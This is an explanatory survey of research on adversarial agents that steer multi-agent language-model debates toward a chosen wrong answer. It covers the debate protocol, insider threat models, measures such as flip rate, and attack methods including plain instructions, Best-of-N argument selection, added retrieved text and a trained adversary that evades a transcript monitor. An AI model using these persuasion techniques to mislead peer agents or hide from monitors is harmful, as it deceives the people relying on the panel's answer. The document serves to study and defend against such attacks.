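# Adversarial agents that steer multi-agent debate toward a chosen wrong answer

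## How multi-agent debate works and what counts as steering it

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds and then settle on one answer. Each model is called an agent, and together the agents form the panel. Debate is meant to improve accuracy, since an agent that has made a calculation error may correct it after reading a peer's working.

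An adversary is an agent on the panel that tries to lead the others to a wrong answer. If whoever controls the adversary chose that wrong answer before the debate began, it is called the target answer. The other agents, which try to answer correctly, are the honest agents. Some papers call them benign agents or defenders, and call the adversary an insider, an attacker or a malicious agent.

Studies of such attacks report damage ranging from about 3% of correct answers lost to a panel's accuracy falling by more than half. The results vary partly because of the models and the adversary's skill, and partly because of how studies count damage. A wrong final answer can mean that the honest agents gave up a correct one, or only that the adversary's own vote changed the result.

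### The protocol

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) described the protocol that later attack studies adopted.

1. Each agent receives the question and answers it alone, giving its reasoning along with the answer.
2. The program that runs the debate copies the other agents' responses into each agent's prompt (the text a model reads before it writes) and asks the agent to use them as advice and give an updated answer.
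3. Each agent writes a new response, which may keep the old answer or change it.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, after which the program counts the final answers and returns the most common one.

The vote in step 4 is a later addition. Du and colleagues reported that their agents almost always agreed on one answer, and they compared debate with a baseline in which agents took a majority vote without any exchange. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) and *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) both end the debate with a majority vote over the last round's answers.

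In an example from Du and colleagues, debate corrects a wrong answer. Two agents were asked how many gems are in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent set up the algebra wrongly, resorted to trial values and answered 225. The second worked through the steps and correctly answered 595. After seeing the second agent's solution, the first corrected the number of rubies to 140 but still misread the line about emeralds and answered 560. After one more round, both answered 595.

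The exchange also improved average accuracy in those experiments. With three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic problems was 67.0% for a single agent, 69.0% for a majority vote without exchange and 81.8% after debate. On grade-school word problems, the figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%. Each test used only a hundred questions and a model that is now long out of date, but the arithmetic results show the protocol working as intended, with most of the gain coming from the exchange and very little from the vote.

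Du and colleagues also found that the agents were rather "agreeable", perhaps because developers train such models to follow instructions and please human raters. Prompts that made an agent hold on to its own solution produced longer debates and better final answers. But when many copies of a model all gave the same answer from the start, it was very hard to persuade any one of them to change it. An adversary can exploit the agents' agreeableness, but it should have the most trouble on questions the honest agents know well.

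Debate setups vary between studies, and round counts are not directly comparable. Amayuelas and colleagues count the independent answers as the first round, so their three rounds contain two exchanges. Wynn and colleagues count them as round zero, so their two rounds also contain two exchanges. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, ran five rounds and had every agent finish a round before any could read the others' responses from it. When responses grow too long for the prompt, some researchers have a model summarise them first, so the other agents read a summary of what the adversary wrote rather than the full response.

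### The adversary's seat

Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, give the fullest account of what the adversary can and cannot do. They call it an insider, a term from computer security for someone with legitimate access and a hidden aim. In their description, every agent in every round reads its context, which holds the question, its own instructions and the earlier messages and answers visible to it, and then produces a message for the others and a declared answer. The adversary does the same, in the same format, and can influence the debate only through its message and declared answer. It cannot change the honest agents' instructions, their weights (the numbers that fix a model's behaviour) or the tally. Attackers who alter other agents' messages or pose as several agents have powers that the insider lacks.

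The studies differ a good deal in what the adversary knows beforehand. Ju and colleagues tell it the number of agents, who reads whom, and the honest agents' instructions. They also give it transcripts of past debates and a limited number of live ones to practise on. Amayuelas and colleagues assume far less preparation. They give an ordinary model a wrong answer, instruct it to convince the others, and remind it after each round to keep to that answer. Nilayam and colleagues do much the same, but hold the adversary to the honest agents' length limit so that it cannot win by writing more.

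In these set-ups, the researchers know the correct answers, which an adversary outside the laboratory might not. Amayuelas and colleagues select an incorrect answer for the adversary, and Nilayam and colleagues make a plausible wrong number by changing the correct one slightly. Someone trying to steer a real panel would start from the conclusion they wanted, perhaps without knowing or caring whether it was true. On some questions that conclusion might turn out to be correct, and on others the panel might have reached it unaided.

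### No agreement, a wrong answer, the target answer

An adversary can disrupt a debate without steering the agents toward a particular answer. In one of the two case studies by Ju and colleagues, three honest agents and an insider start at random whole-number positions between 0 and 20, and the honest agents succeed if they all reach the same position within ten rounds. No position is better than another, and the insider only has to stop the honest agents from agreeing. A trained insider cut their rate of agreement from 45.8% to 14.0%.

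Computer scientists have studied this failure for decades as Byzantine faults, in which a member of a distributed system may behave arbitrarily, including by lying. Classical theory holds that a suitable algorithm can bring the honest members to agreement if N ≥ 3B + 1, where N is the number of members and B the number of Byzantine ones. Four members should therefore be able to tolerate one liar. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) found that language models working from prompts alone can fail to agree even when N is well above this minimum.

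A failure to agree does not prove that there was an adversary either. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) ran hundreds of simulations of a similar game and found that agreement was unreliable even among honest agents, and less reliable in larger groups. Adding a few Byzantine members reduced reliability further. Most failures were stalls and timeouts, and in only a minority did the group quietly accept a corrupted value.

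Steering a debate toward a chosen wrong answer is different from just causing the panel to err. Most accuracy figures don't show this difference because they don't record which wrong answer the panel chose. Any error will do for an adversary that wants to make the panel useless, but one that wants a particular supplier recommended gains nothing if the panel wrongly recommends another.

Steering in the strict sense means that the honest agents end on the target answer. Ju and colleagues train their debating insider with a reward that is positive if the majority of honest agents settles on the target and negative if it settles on the correct option. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) also includes a test that counts an attack as successful when the group's final consensus is one specific answer. The adversary succeeded in 21.4% of attempts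 from one of the five seats and in 42.9% from each of the other four. These success rates can't be calculated from a fall in accuracy alone, because a question with four options has three wrong answers.

### The measures

Amayuelas and colleagues follow an attacked debate from its first round to its last. Their accuracy change is

ΔAcc = Acc(last round) − Acc(first round),

where Acc is the share of questions on which the majority vote is right. A negative value means that the panel got worse as the debate went on. The adversary votes in both rounds, so its ballot weighs on both terms of the subtraction. The same researchers also compare the final accuracy of attacked and clean debates, and there the ballot weighs on one side only.

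Accuracy change leaves open whether the honest agents moved towards the adversary. Adversary agreement fills that gap. For a round t, with N questions and M agents of which one is the adversary,

Agr(t) = (honest answers in round t that match the adversary's answer) ÷ (N × (M − 1)).

Steering is best measured by the change in adversary agreement, because some honest agents will reach the same wrong answer on their own. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, adversary agreement was 22.7% before any agent had read a message. By the third round it had risen to 62.8%, while the accuracy of the vote had fallen from 47.2% to 21.6%. Amayuelas and colleagues treat a drop in accuracy together with a rise in agreement as the sign of a persuasive adversary.

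Agreement is also an imperfect measure because it counts matches on correct answers, and an adversary does not always follow its instructions. With GPT-4o on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, the adversary gave the correct answer on 33% of questions in the first round and 16% in the last. Agreement with it fell from 33.5% to 23.5% over the same rounds. That fall cannot safely be attributed to resistance by the honest agents, because the adversary's own answers were also changing.

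Nilayam and colleagues leave the vote aside and look at each change of answer by an honest agent. Their harmful-revision rate is

harmful-revision rate = (answer changes that end in a wrong answer) ÷ (all answer changes).

A change of answer counts as harmful here if it goes from right to wrong or from one wrong answer to another. The main measurements come from the first revision, when the only new information an honest agent has is one round of its peers' responses.

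This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often agents change their answers. In a panel of three copies of Llama-3.1-70B with no adversary, working on the harder problems of the MATH benchmark, 89.1% of answer changes ended in a wrong answer. But the agents changed their answers only 12.3% of the time, so harmful changes made up about 11% of all steps from one answer to the next. A rate that starts at 89% also has little room to rise. When Nilayam and colleagues turned one of the three copies into an adversary, the rate was 87.2%, which on its own would suggest that the adversary had no effect.

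They therefore added a measure that covers the whole debate. Let C₀ be the set of questions that every honest agent answers correctly at the start, and C_F the part of that set that every honest agent still answers correctly at the end. Then

flip rate = (|C₀| − |C_F|) ÷ |C₀|,

where the bars stand for the number of questions in a set. On the panel just described, the flip rate went from 13.6% without the adversary to 30.8% with it. One lost answer is enough to count a question as flipped, so the rate tends to rise with the number of honest seats, and a fair comparison holds that number fixed. The flip rate also passes over every question on which the honest agents disagreed at the outset, where an adversary may well find its easiest openings.

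"Attack success rate" is the most common label and the least settled. In its plainest sense it is the share of initially correct honest answers that end up wrong under attack:

attack success rate = (initially correct honest answers that end wrong) ÷ (initially correct honest answers).

*MADBench* (2026), a benchmark for the security of multi-agent debate, calls this quantity the correct-to-wrong rate and uses "attack success rate" only for attacks that manipulate the panel's final output. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems* defines success as the group ending on a specific answer. Because these definitions differ, a success rate means little unless its definition is given.

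Two more terms describe the honest agent rather than the result of an attack. Conformity is a model's tendency to adopt its peers' answer regardless of how good their reasons are. Susceptibility, written ψ, is the weight that an agent in a mathematical model of opinion gives to its peers rather than to its own starting belief. An agent with ψ = 0 keeps its starting belief, and one with ψ = 1 relies entirely on its peers.

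### What the adversary's vote does by itself

Suppose that three agents vote, that each is right with probability p, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which has probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For p = 0.8 this comes to 89.6%. If one of the three agents always votes wrong, the two honest agents must both be right to outvote it, which has probability p², or 64%. The panel's accuracy falls by 25.6 percentage points, even though no honest agent has changed its answer or read a message.

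Amayuelas and colleagues work through this case in an appendix. The general formula printed there mistakenly requires only one correct honest vote on a panel of three, but their worked case correctly requires two. They also consider agents with unequal accuracy. If the three are right 75%, 80% and 85% of the time, the vote is right on 89.75% of questions, but this falls to 60% if the most accurate agent becomes the adversary.

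The loss can also be written as 2p²(1 − p). It is zero when the honest agents are always right or always wrong, and it peaks at 29.6 percentage points when p = 2/3. So models of middling ability will look more vulnerable than strong ones, even if neither can be persuaded. A single wrong vote does less damage in a larger panel. With five agents at p = 0.8, replacing one with an agent that always votes wrong lowers the majority's accuracy from 94.2% to 81.9%, about half the loss of a three-agent panel.

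The adversary's own vote also helps the target answer win, even if the adversary persuades no one. Suppose each question has four options and an honest agent that errs is equally likely to choose any of the three wrong ones. With two honest agents and an adversary that always votes for the target, the target wins a majority in about 13% of votes, because an honest agent sometimes chooses it by mistake. Another 22% of votes end in a three-way split, which the tie-breaking rule decides. With three honest agents, the target would win a majority only about 1.3% of the time, so the adversary's vote raises its apparent success tenfold without any persuasion.

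Real panels depart from this model, mostly in the honest agents' favour. In the GPT-3.5 debates on TruthfulQA, the honest agents were right 55.5% of the time in the first round. If their answers were independent, the vote would be right 0.555², or about 31%, of the time, but Amayuelas and colleagues recorded 47.2%. Copies of one model tend to be right on the same questions, the adversary occasionally gave the correct answer, and ties may have been resolved in favour of the correct answer, all of which would raise the vote's accuracy. Still, the vote was about 8 percentage points less accurate than the average honest agent before the agents had seen each other's answers.

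In those debates, the adversary then persuaded the honest agents on a large scale, and their own accuracy fell from 55.5% to 28.3% over two exchanges. With GPT-4o on the same questions, the honest agents' accuracy barely changed, from 66.6% to 65.3%, and the vote's accuracy rose from 57.4% to 60.0%. The GPT-4o panel still finished several points below its honest members, but nearly all of that gap was there from the start, so it is not good evidence that the adversary persuaded them.

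An attack can change a debate's final output while changing few honest agents' answers. In *MADBench*, when three of five agents were compromised and all gave the same wrong answer, the attack success rate on the final output was 28.30%. (Three matching votes would win any plain majority of five, so this rate presumably also reflects how the benchmark reaches and scores its final output.) In the worst case the benchmark records, only 3.26% of the honest agents that started with a correct answer ended with a wrong one. The benchmark's developers suggest that more careful arguments and supporting evidence might raise the 3.26% figure, but leave this for later work.

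At the other extreme, Ju and colleagues take the majority over the three honest agents alone, so the adversary's own vote does not count. Their trained adversary still lowered the accuracy of the majority vote from 69.1% to 25.6% by getting the honest agents, copies of a 2026 model called Qwen3.5-9B, to change their answers. The two results do not conflict, because the models and questions differ and an adversary trained to persuade is a stronger test than agents that merely stick to the same wrong answer.

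The studies divide on this point of method as follows.

| Study | What it scores | Adversary's own vote |
|---|---|---|
| Amayuelas and colleagues | Majority vote of the whole panel; agreement with the adversary | Included in the vote |
| *MADBench*, attack success rate | Final output of the panel | Can affect the output |
| *MADBench*, correct-to-wrong rate | Honest agents that were right at the start | Excluded |
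| Ju and colleagues, debate | Honest agents' accuracy and their majority vote | Excluded |
| Nilayam and colleagues | Honest agents' changes of answer | Excluded |

Both ways of counting are useful. The total loss, including the effect of the adversary's own vote, matters to anyone who relies on the panel's voted answer, while counting only the honest agents shows whether a model gives way to bad arguments. The remedies also differ, because a better voting rule may limit the effect of the adversary's vote but cannot restore a correct answer that every honest agent has dropped.

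### The clean debate as baseline

Honest agents can abandon correct answers even without an adversary. In a debate about a toy factory that Du and colleagues published as an example of failure, an agent reached the correct answer of 18 toys an hour in the second round, but both agents settled on 3.6 in the third.

Wynn and colleagues measured the effect by comparing a majority vote on the agents' first answers with a majority vote after debate. They tested ten groups of three agents, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all models from before 2025. On CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, all ten groups did worse after debating. The largest loss on any of the three benchmarks was 12 points, on MMLU, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. Debate helped some other groups, such as one GPT-4o-mini agent with two Llama agents, which rose from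 88.4% to 92.8% on grade-school mathematics.

An attacked debate should therefore be compared with a clean one that uses the same models, questions and number of rounds. The difference in flip rate is the adversary's effect, and the remaining flips would be expected without one. This comparison can remove an apparent effect altogether. When Nilayam and colleagues put an adversarial copy of GPT-4.1 on a panel with two honest copies, the flip rate on hard mathematics problems was 9.1%, or about one secure answer in eleven. The clean panel's flip rate was 8.7%, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. On SciBench, a set of university-level science problems, the same kind of adversary clearly did harm, raising the flip rate from 0.4% to 7.3%.

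A vote taken without any discussion between the agents is a useful third comparison. If debate does worse than this vote on some task even without an adversary, as it did in Wynn and colleagues' tests on CommonSenseQA, skipping the debate may be the sensible response to the risk of an adversary.

### Use in practice

Researchers give several reasons to expect such panels outside the laboratory. Amayuelas and colleagues say networks of agents could be useful in software development and simulated court proceedings, and they expect agents controlled by different parties to work together. Ju and colleagues write that developers increasingly deploy groups of language models to make collective decisions. Nilayam and colleagues consider a single compromised participant a realistic threat in pipelines that take in output from third-party models or tools.

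These are arguments about plausibility. Amayuelas and colleagues state that their debates do not represent a deployed application. In all the attack studies, the researchers built the panel, supplied the adversary, and used benchmark questions with known answers. The results measure what an adversary can do under those conditions, not how often anyone has tried to steer a panel in real use or how successful they were.

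## An agent instructed to defend a wrong answer

The simplest adversary is an ordinary language model told to argue for a wrong answer. Amayuelas and colleagues published the first systematic test of one in November 2024. Every model they used is now out of date, so their figures are only of historical interest, but later studies kept much of the design.

### The 2024 experiment

Each panel had three copies of the same model, one of which was the adversary. Each debate had three rounds, which allowed two exchanges. Amayuelas and colleagues avoided two-agent panels because the adversary could deny the honest agent a majority, and they avoided two-round debates because those allow only one exchange.

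They tested five models in turn: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters (Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and Yi 1.5). The questions came from four multiple-choice benchmarks. Two, MMLU and TruthfulQA, appeared in the previous section. MedMCQA draws on Indian medical entrance exams, and SCALR tests legal reasoning with questions put to the Supreme Court.

The researchers sampled 100 questions from each benchmark and ran the debates five times. The repeats show how much the results vary between runs, but they don't make up for the small sample. A score near 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of about five percentage points as an estimate for the whole benchmark, so differences of a few points mean little.

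The adversary had to stick to its assigned option and argue against the other agents' answers. The honest agents had the usual debate instructions, with no hint that a participant might be lying. They saw their peers' responses without names, so they could not easily keep track of who had argued for what.

### One debate in detail

One question was why C and C++ programs are prone to buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The correct option was that predefined functions do not check string boundaries. The adversary had to defend another option, that the external memory has no storage check. All three agents were copies of GPT-3.5.

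Both honest agents began with the correct option, and one of them named standard functions that copy text without checking its length. The adversary went through the options in order, conceded that these functions lack boundary checks, raised a counterargument, and concluded in favour of its own option.

By then, each honest agent had read one response for the correct option and one for the wrong one. One switched, saying the adversary's option was "more encompassing", while the other kept its answer. In the second exchange, the remaining honest agent read two responses for the wrong option and none for the correct one. It switched too, citing a balance between specific and general causes, and the panel voted unanimously for the wrong answer.

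In the published excerpts, neither honest agent points to a mistake in its earlier reasoning. Both came to prefer the option that sounded broader, although the question asked for a cause. We can't attribute the second switch to the adversary's argument alone, because by then the last honest agent was the only one still holding its answer.

### Changes over the rounds

The table shows how much the attacked panels changed between the first and last rounds, in percentage points. Each range covers the four benchmarks. Amayuelas and colleagues judged attacks by the measures in the first two columns of figures, and the last column is calculated from their round-by-round results.

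| Model in all three seats | Accuracy of the vote | Agreement with the adversary | Honest agents' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −29.6 to −20.0 | +27.5 to +40.1 | −28.1 to −21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | −25.4 to −12.2 | +32.9 to +42.9 | −27.2 to −15.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −23.2 to −9.2 | +17.7 to +29.9 | −19.9 to −9.7 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 to −8.6 | +9.8 to +23.4 | −15.9 to −8.2 |
| GPT-4o | −6.0 to +8.8 | −10.4 to −4.7 | −6.9 to +5.0 |

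The accuracy of GPT-3.5 panels' votes fell by 20 to 30 points on every benchmark, while agreement with the adversary rose by 28 to 40 points. The honest agents' own accuracy fell by about as much, so the votes got worse because honest agents changed their answers. The worst result was for Llama on the medical questions, where the honest agents' accuracy fell from 43.1% to 15.9%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. 72.9% of their final answers matched the adversary's. Debates without an adversary can also lose correct answers, but that would not explain why so many honest answers matched the adversary's.

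With GPT-4o, agreement with the adversary fell on all four benchmarks. The adversary often lapsed on MMLU by giving the correct answer at first, and it also lapsed on the other three. In the first round it was correct on 11% of TruthfulQA questions, 12% of SCALR and 25% of MedMCQA, and it was correct less often by the last round.

The TruthfulQA figures still indicate fairly firmly that the honest agents' agreement with the adversary on wrong answers rose by less than one point during the debate, if it rose at all. Total agreement was 33.6% in the first round, and at most 11.2 points of that can have been on correct answers, so at least 22.4% of honest answers matched a wrong answer from the adversary before any exchange. In the last round, total agreement was 23.2%. GPT-4o did less well on the medical questions, where the honest agents' accuracy fell from 75.7% to 68.9%.

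This comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4o was hard to persuade or argued only weakly for the wrong answer, because the adversary was always a copy of the honest agents. In 2026, Nilayam and colleagues addressed the second possibility by using an adversary only if it reliably gave a wrong answer in the first round. Their GPT-4.1 panels still resisted on hard mathematics but resisted less on university science, which suggests that a model's resistance also depends on the questions.

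### Why the headline loss is larger

Amayuelas and colleagues report that the attack lowers the panel's accuracy by 10% to almost 40%, but the largest drop in their table is 29.6 points. They also report that all five models declined under attack, but in the table GPT-4o's vote improved on two benchmarks. The table compares the first and last rounds of attacked debates, whereas the 10% to almost 40% range compares the last rounds of attacked and clean debates.

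Write C for the final accuracy of a clean panel, F for the attacked panel's accuracy in its first round, and L for its accuracy in the last. Then

C − L = (C − F) + (F − L).

The headline drop, C − L, is the sum of C − F and F − L. The table gives F − L with its sign reversed, as L − F. C − F includes the harm that the adversary's wrong vote does before any agent has read a message, as well as whatever a clean panel gains or loses by debating.

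In all twenty combinations of model and benchmark, the first-round vote was 4.0 to 13.4 points less accurate than the average honest agent. A vote among three honest copies of a model would normally be at least about as accurate as one copy alone. A headline loss at the lower end of the range could therefore arise without any persuasion.

GPT-4o shows the same pattern on the legal questions as on TruthfulQA, but with a wider gap between the honest agents and the vote. The honest agents' accuracy rose from 70.0% to 74.9% during the attack, while the vote's final accuracy was 66.9%.

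### Selecting arguments and adding background text

Amayuelas and colleagues tried two ways of strengthening the adversary without training it. In one, called Best-of-N, the adversary writes several candidate arguments each round and a scoring model selects the most convincing.

For each candidate, the scoring model reads the question, the candidate and a dummy argument. The dummy asserts the correct answer but gives no reasons for it. The scoring model then has to say which of the two debaters is correct, and the candidate's score is

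s(a) = log P(the scoring model chooses a over the dummy).

If the scoring model picks the dummy over the candidate, the candidate gets a score of −100. Only the candidate with the highest score goes into the debate.

The method has two limits as a model of a real attack. Whoever runs it must know the correct answer to write the dummy. The scores also measure how well an argument does against a bare assertion, but the honest agents in the debate have reasons for their answers, so an argument that easily beats the dummy may still fail against them.

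The researchers also gave the adversary background text, taken from relevant parts of the web pages that TruthfulQA links to for its questions. This imitates retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents and adds them to a model's prompt. The researchers expected an adversary that knew more about the subject to argue better.

The next table gives the results for GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, again as changes from the first round to the last, in percentage points.

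| Attack | Accuracy of the vote | Agreement with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | +2.6 | −10.4 |
| Best-of-N | −5.0 | −9.2 |
| Added background text | +0.5 | +2.5 |

Best-of-N turned a small gain in accuracy into a small loss but hardly affected agreement. Background text raised agreement by 12.9 points relative to the plain attack, while accuracy stayed almost level. Neither aid produced both the fall in accuracy and the rise in agreement that mark a persuasive adversary. The accuracy differences are also close to what chance could produce with only 100 questions.

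For GPT-3.5, Best-of-N helped the adversary, but added text made the attack slightly less effective. Amayuelas and colleagues suggest that the plain attack already worked well, or that GPT-3.5 could not use the added text.

In the abstract of *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that Best-of-N and retrieval can make flawed arguments seem more credible, even when the retrieved material is poor. If so, retrieval helps an adversary partly by making its arguments look supported by evidence, whereas the 2024 study suggested that it helps by giving the adversary better knowledge. It would also mean that an adversary doesn't need good sources.

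The main figures in that abstract are close to the earlier ones. A single adversary lowered the system's accuracy by 10–40% and raised consensus on wrong answers by more than 30%. The accuracy loss may again partly reflect the adversary's own vote, so the rise in wrong consensus is better evidence of persuasion. Kraidia and colleagues also agree with the 2024 study that simple warnings, extra agents and extra rounds are not reliable protection.

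Ju and colleagues reproduced both versions of Best-of-N against their Qwen3.5-9B panel, as baselines for their trained adversary. One of the three honest agents had instructions that made it suggestible, and the adversary was the smaller Qwen3-4B. On 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the honest agents scored 68.9% without an attack. An untrained adversary with instructions alone lowered their score to 61.0%. The 2024 study's version of Best-of-N lowered it to 57.8%, and the version by Kraidia and colleagues lowered it to 56.4%.

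The instructions lowered the honest agents' scores on this panel by about eight points, and selecting arguments lowered them by another three to five. None of this loss comes from the adversary's own vote. The gap between the two versions of Best-of-N is within the variation between runs.

The same test gives some evidence that the adversary steered debates toward the target answer. A separate model read each transcript and tried to identify the adversary. In 33.5% of debates with the 2024 version, the honest majority chose the target and this monitor failed to identify the adversary. Without an attack, the honest majority chose a wrong answer, whether the target or another, on only 30.9% of questions. So even if all of those wrong answers had been the target, the adversary must have led additional majorities to choose it.

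### Speaking order and group size

Zhang, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *When Allies Turn Foes*, varied the debate format and group size. They used one to five honest agents and one or two adversaries, usually over three rounds. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B, which is trained to reason at length before it answers.

The adversary's instructions were nearly the same as in the 2024 study, and the wrong answer it was told to defend was always the option listed after the correct one. The researchers checked a sample of the adversary's explanations by hand and found confused concepts, calculation mistakes and logical fallacies. The adversary followed its instructions in 95% to 98% of cases, depending on the question set, so the failures to follow instructions that complicate the GPT-4o results were rare here.

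Zhang and colleagues compared three formats:

- In simultaneous debate, each agent reads only the responses from the previous round, as in the 2024 study.
- In one-by-one debate, agents speak in turn from the start, so a later speaker may read the adversary's argument before giving any answer of its own.
- In the mixed format, agents answer independently in the first round and speak in turn afterwards.

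Agents generally resisted the adversary best in simultaneous debate and worst in one-by-one debate, though this order did not hold at every group size. The 2024 losses occurred in simultaneous debate, which later proved the most resistant of these formats.

The researchers scored resistance with what they call the System Defense Index. For one question it equals

SDI = [T₁ ÷ (T + 1)] × (1 − m),

where T is the number of rounds, T₁ is the average round in which honest agents first adopt the target, and m is the share of honest responses, over all rounds, that match it. If no honest agent adopts the target, T₁ is set to T + 1 and the index is 1. The calculation leaves out honest agents that gave the target answer in the first round.

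This index depends heavily on timing. In a three-round debate with one honest agent, if that agent adopts the target in round two and keeps it, the index is 2/4 × 1/3, or about 0.17. If the agent holds out until round three, the index is 3/4 × 2/3, or 0.50. A format that only delays the adversary will therefore look much more resistant when the debate stops after three rounds. One-by-one debate may be worse than its scores suggest, because the index does not count agents that the adversary wins over in the first round.

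Changes in accuracy are easier to interpret. The next table shows the change in percentage points from the first round to the last, with one adversary and the mixed format, on questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and CommonsenseQA.

| Model | 1 honest agent | 2 honest agents | 3 honest agents | 4 honest agents | 5 honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −58 | −45 | −34 | −25 | −17 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −52 | −32 | −13 | −5 | −8 |
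| Llama-3.3-70B | −58 | −31 | −16 | −7 | −6 |
| QwQ-32B | −14 | −5 | −2 | −2 | −5 |

These figures appear to cover only honest agents. With two adversaries and one honest agent, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by 78 points, which could not happen if the adversaries' wrong answers counted in the score throughout.

The results confirm that plain instructions can be enough to change honest agents' answers, including those of models newer than GPT-4o. Two honest copies of GPT-4.1-mini lost 32 points to a single adversary. The results also qualify the 2024 study's conclusion that extra agents help little, since losses shrank considerably as more honest agents joined. QwQ-32B was the most resistant of the four models, but its two-agent panel lost 5 points against one adversary and 47 against two.

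The format also seems to affect how quickly accuracy falls. With two honest copies of GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by 30 points in the first exchange and 15 in the second. In the 2024 debates on MMLU, the honest GPT-3.5 agents lost 9 points in the first exchange and 19 in the second. When agents speak in turn, one that has just switched its answer can influence the next speaker within the same round. In simultaneous debate, the others don't see the new answer until the next round, as in the buffer-overflow example.

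Amayuelas and colleagues observed that honest agents did not return to the correct answer once they had left it, but Zhang and colleagues describe a debate in which one did. The question was about where a hash table, a data structure, places its entries. After receiving the other agents' responses, a copy of Llama-3.3-70B that had accepted the adversary's answer responded that its earlier answer was wrong and switched back to the majority's correct answer.

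In a six-round version, Zhang and colleagues kept the adversary out until the honest agents had reached a consensus, and it then had less effect in every case they tested. Du and colleagues had similarly found that copies of a model that agree from the start are hard to persuade. Asking each agent to double-check its previous answer also helped on average, although it can entrench an agent that started out wrong.

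The index also varied with the type of question. For GPT-4.1-mini facing one adversary, it averaged 0.81 on the mixed knowledge questions, 0.70 on questions about social bias and 0.67 on MuSR, a set of long stories that require several steps of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents hold more firmly to what they know from training than to what they have to work out from a text. But the MuSR test used only 50 questions, and the stories may be harder, which would leave the honest agents less sure of their answers before the adversary says anything.

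## Why honest agents give up a correct answer

An honest agent may give up a correct answer because most of its peers disagree, because a peer sounds sure or has good credentials, because it finds a peer's reasoning plausible, or because it was never sure of the answer. An ordinary debate mixes these causes, since every message contains an answer, reasons and a tone, and usually arrives with other messages. Several research groups have therefore built experiments that vary one cause at a time.

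Agents give up correct answers even when no other agent is trying to mislead them. Wynn and colleagues found that debate often made their panels less accurate. They tracked each agent's answers from round to round, and among the agents that changed their answers, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Agents were most likely to drop a correct answer when no peer shared it, and less likely as more peers did.

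This looks like conformity, but it could also happen because the agent with the correct answer was close to guessing. A question that only one of three agents gets right is probably hard.

The same researchers told the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers. The agents gave up about as many correct answers as before, and in many cases more. This suggests that the agents weren't knowingly trading accuracy for agreement, though it doesn't rule out conformity.

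### Uncertainty without any peers

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents change their answers with no peer involved. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy then answered again in three separate runs, always starting from its own first answer. It reconsidered alone in one run, saw its peers' answers in another, and saw both their answers and their reasoning in the third.

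The copies changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone. The table shows what happened to the 1,918 correct first answers, a total calculated from the published figures.

| What happened to the correct first answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changed it to a wrong answer when reconsidering alone | 452 | 23.6% |
| The agent kept it when alone, but took a peer's wrong answer after seeing the peers' answers | 295 | 15.4% |
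| The agent kept it in both of those runs, but took a peer's wrong answer after also seeing the reasoning | 166 | 8.7% |

Nearly half of the losses in the table occurred without any peer. Some of these are random variation. When GPT-4o answered a set of graduate-level science questions three times under identical conditions, 22.4% of the pairs of responses disagreed. Random variation may also explain some of the losses in the second and third rows, because an answer that stayed the same in one rerun might have changed in another. The sample also contains only questions on which the copies disagreed, and each copy was likely to be least sure of its answers to those questions.

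The wording of the prompt also affects how often models change their answers. On the science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. The usual debate prompt asks for an updated answer, so the prompt by itself may lead agents to change some answers. The rate also varies by model. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when reconsidering alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

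An agent's initial confidence helps predict whether peers will change its answer. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded each model's confidence when it answered alone, then had simulated participants give a wrong answer before the model answered again. Models had been more confident on the questions where they never conformed. Llama 3 8B also conformed more in subjects it knew less well, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and conformity across the 57 subjects of MMLU. The researchers measured confidence but did not manipulate it, so something else about the hard questions could explain part of the pattern.

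### The number of peers

To isolate the effect of group size, Zhu and colleagues had up to nine simulated participants give the same wrong answer, without reasons, before each model answered. The models had answered all of the factual questions correctly when alone, but they gave up the correct answer more often as the number of participants grew.

When the participants gave randomly chosen wrong answers instead of the same one, adding more participants barely affected Llama 3 8B's accuracy. The damage therefore came from the participants' agreement. Adding even one participant with a different wrong answer helped Gemma 2 and Llama 3 keep the correct answer.

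In all four model families tested here, the version trained to follow instructions conformed less than the version without that training, although Du and colleagues had suggested that such training might make models agreeable.

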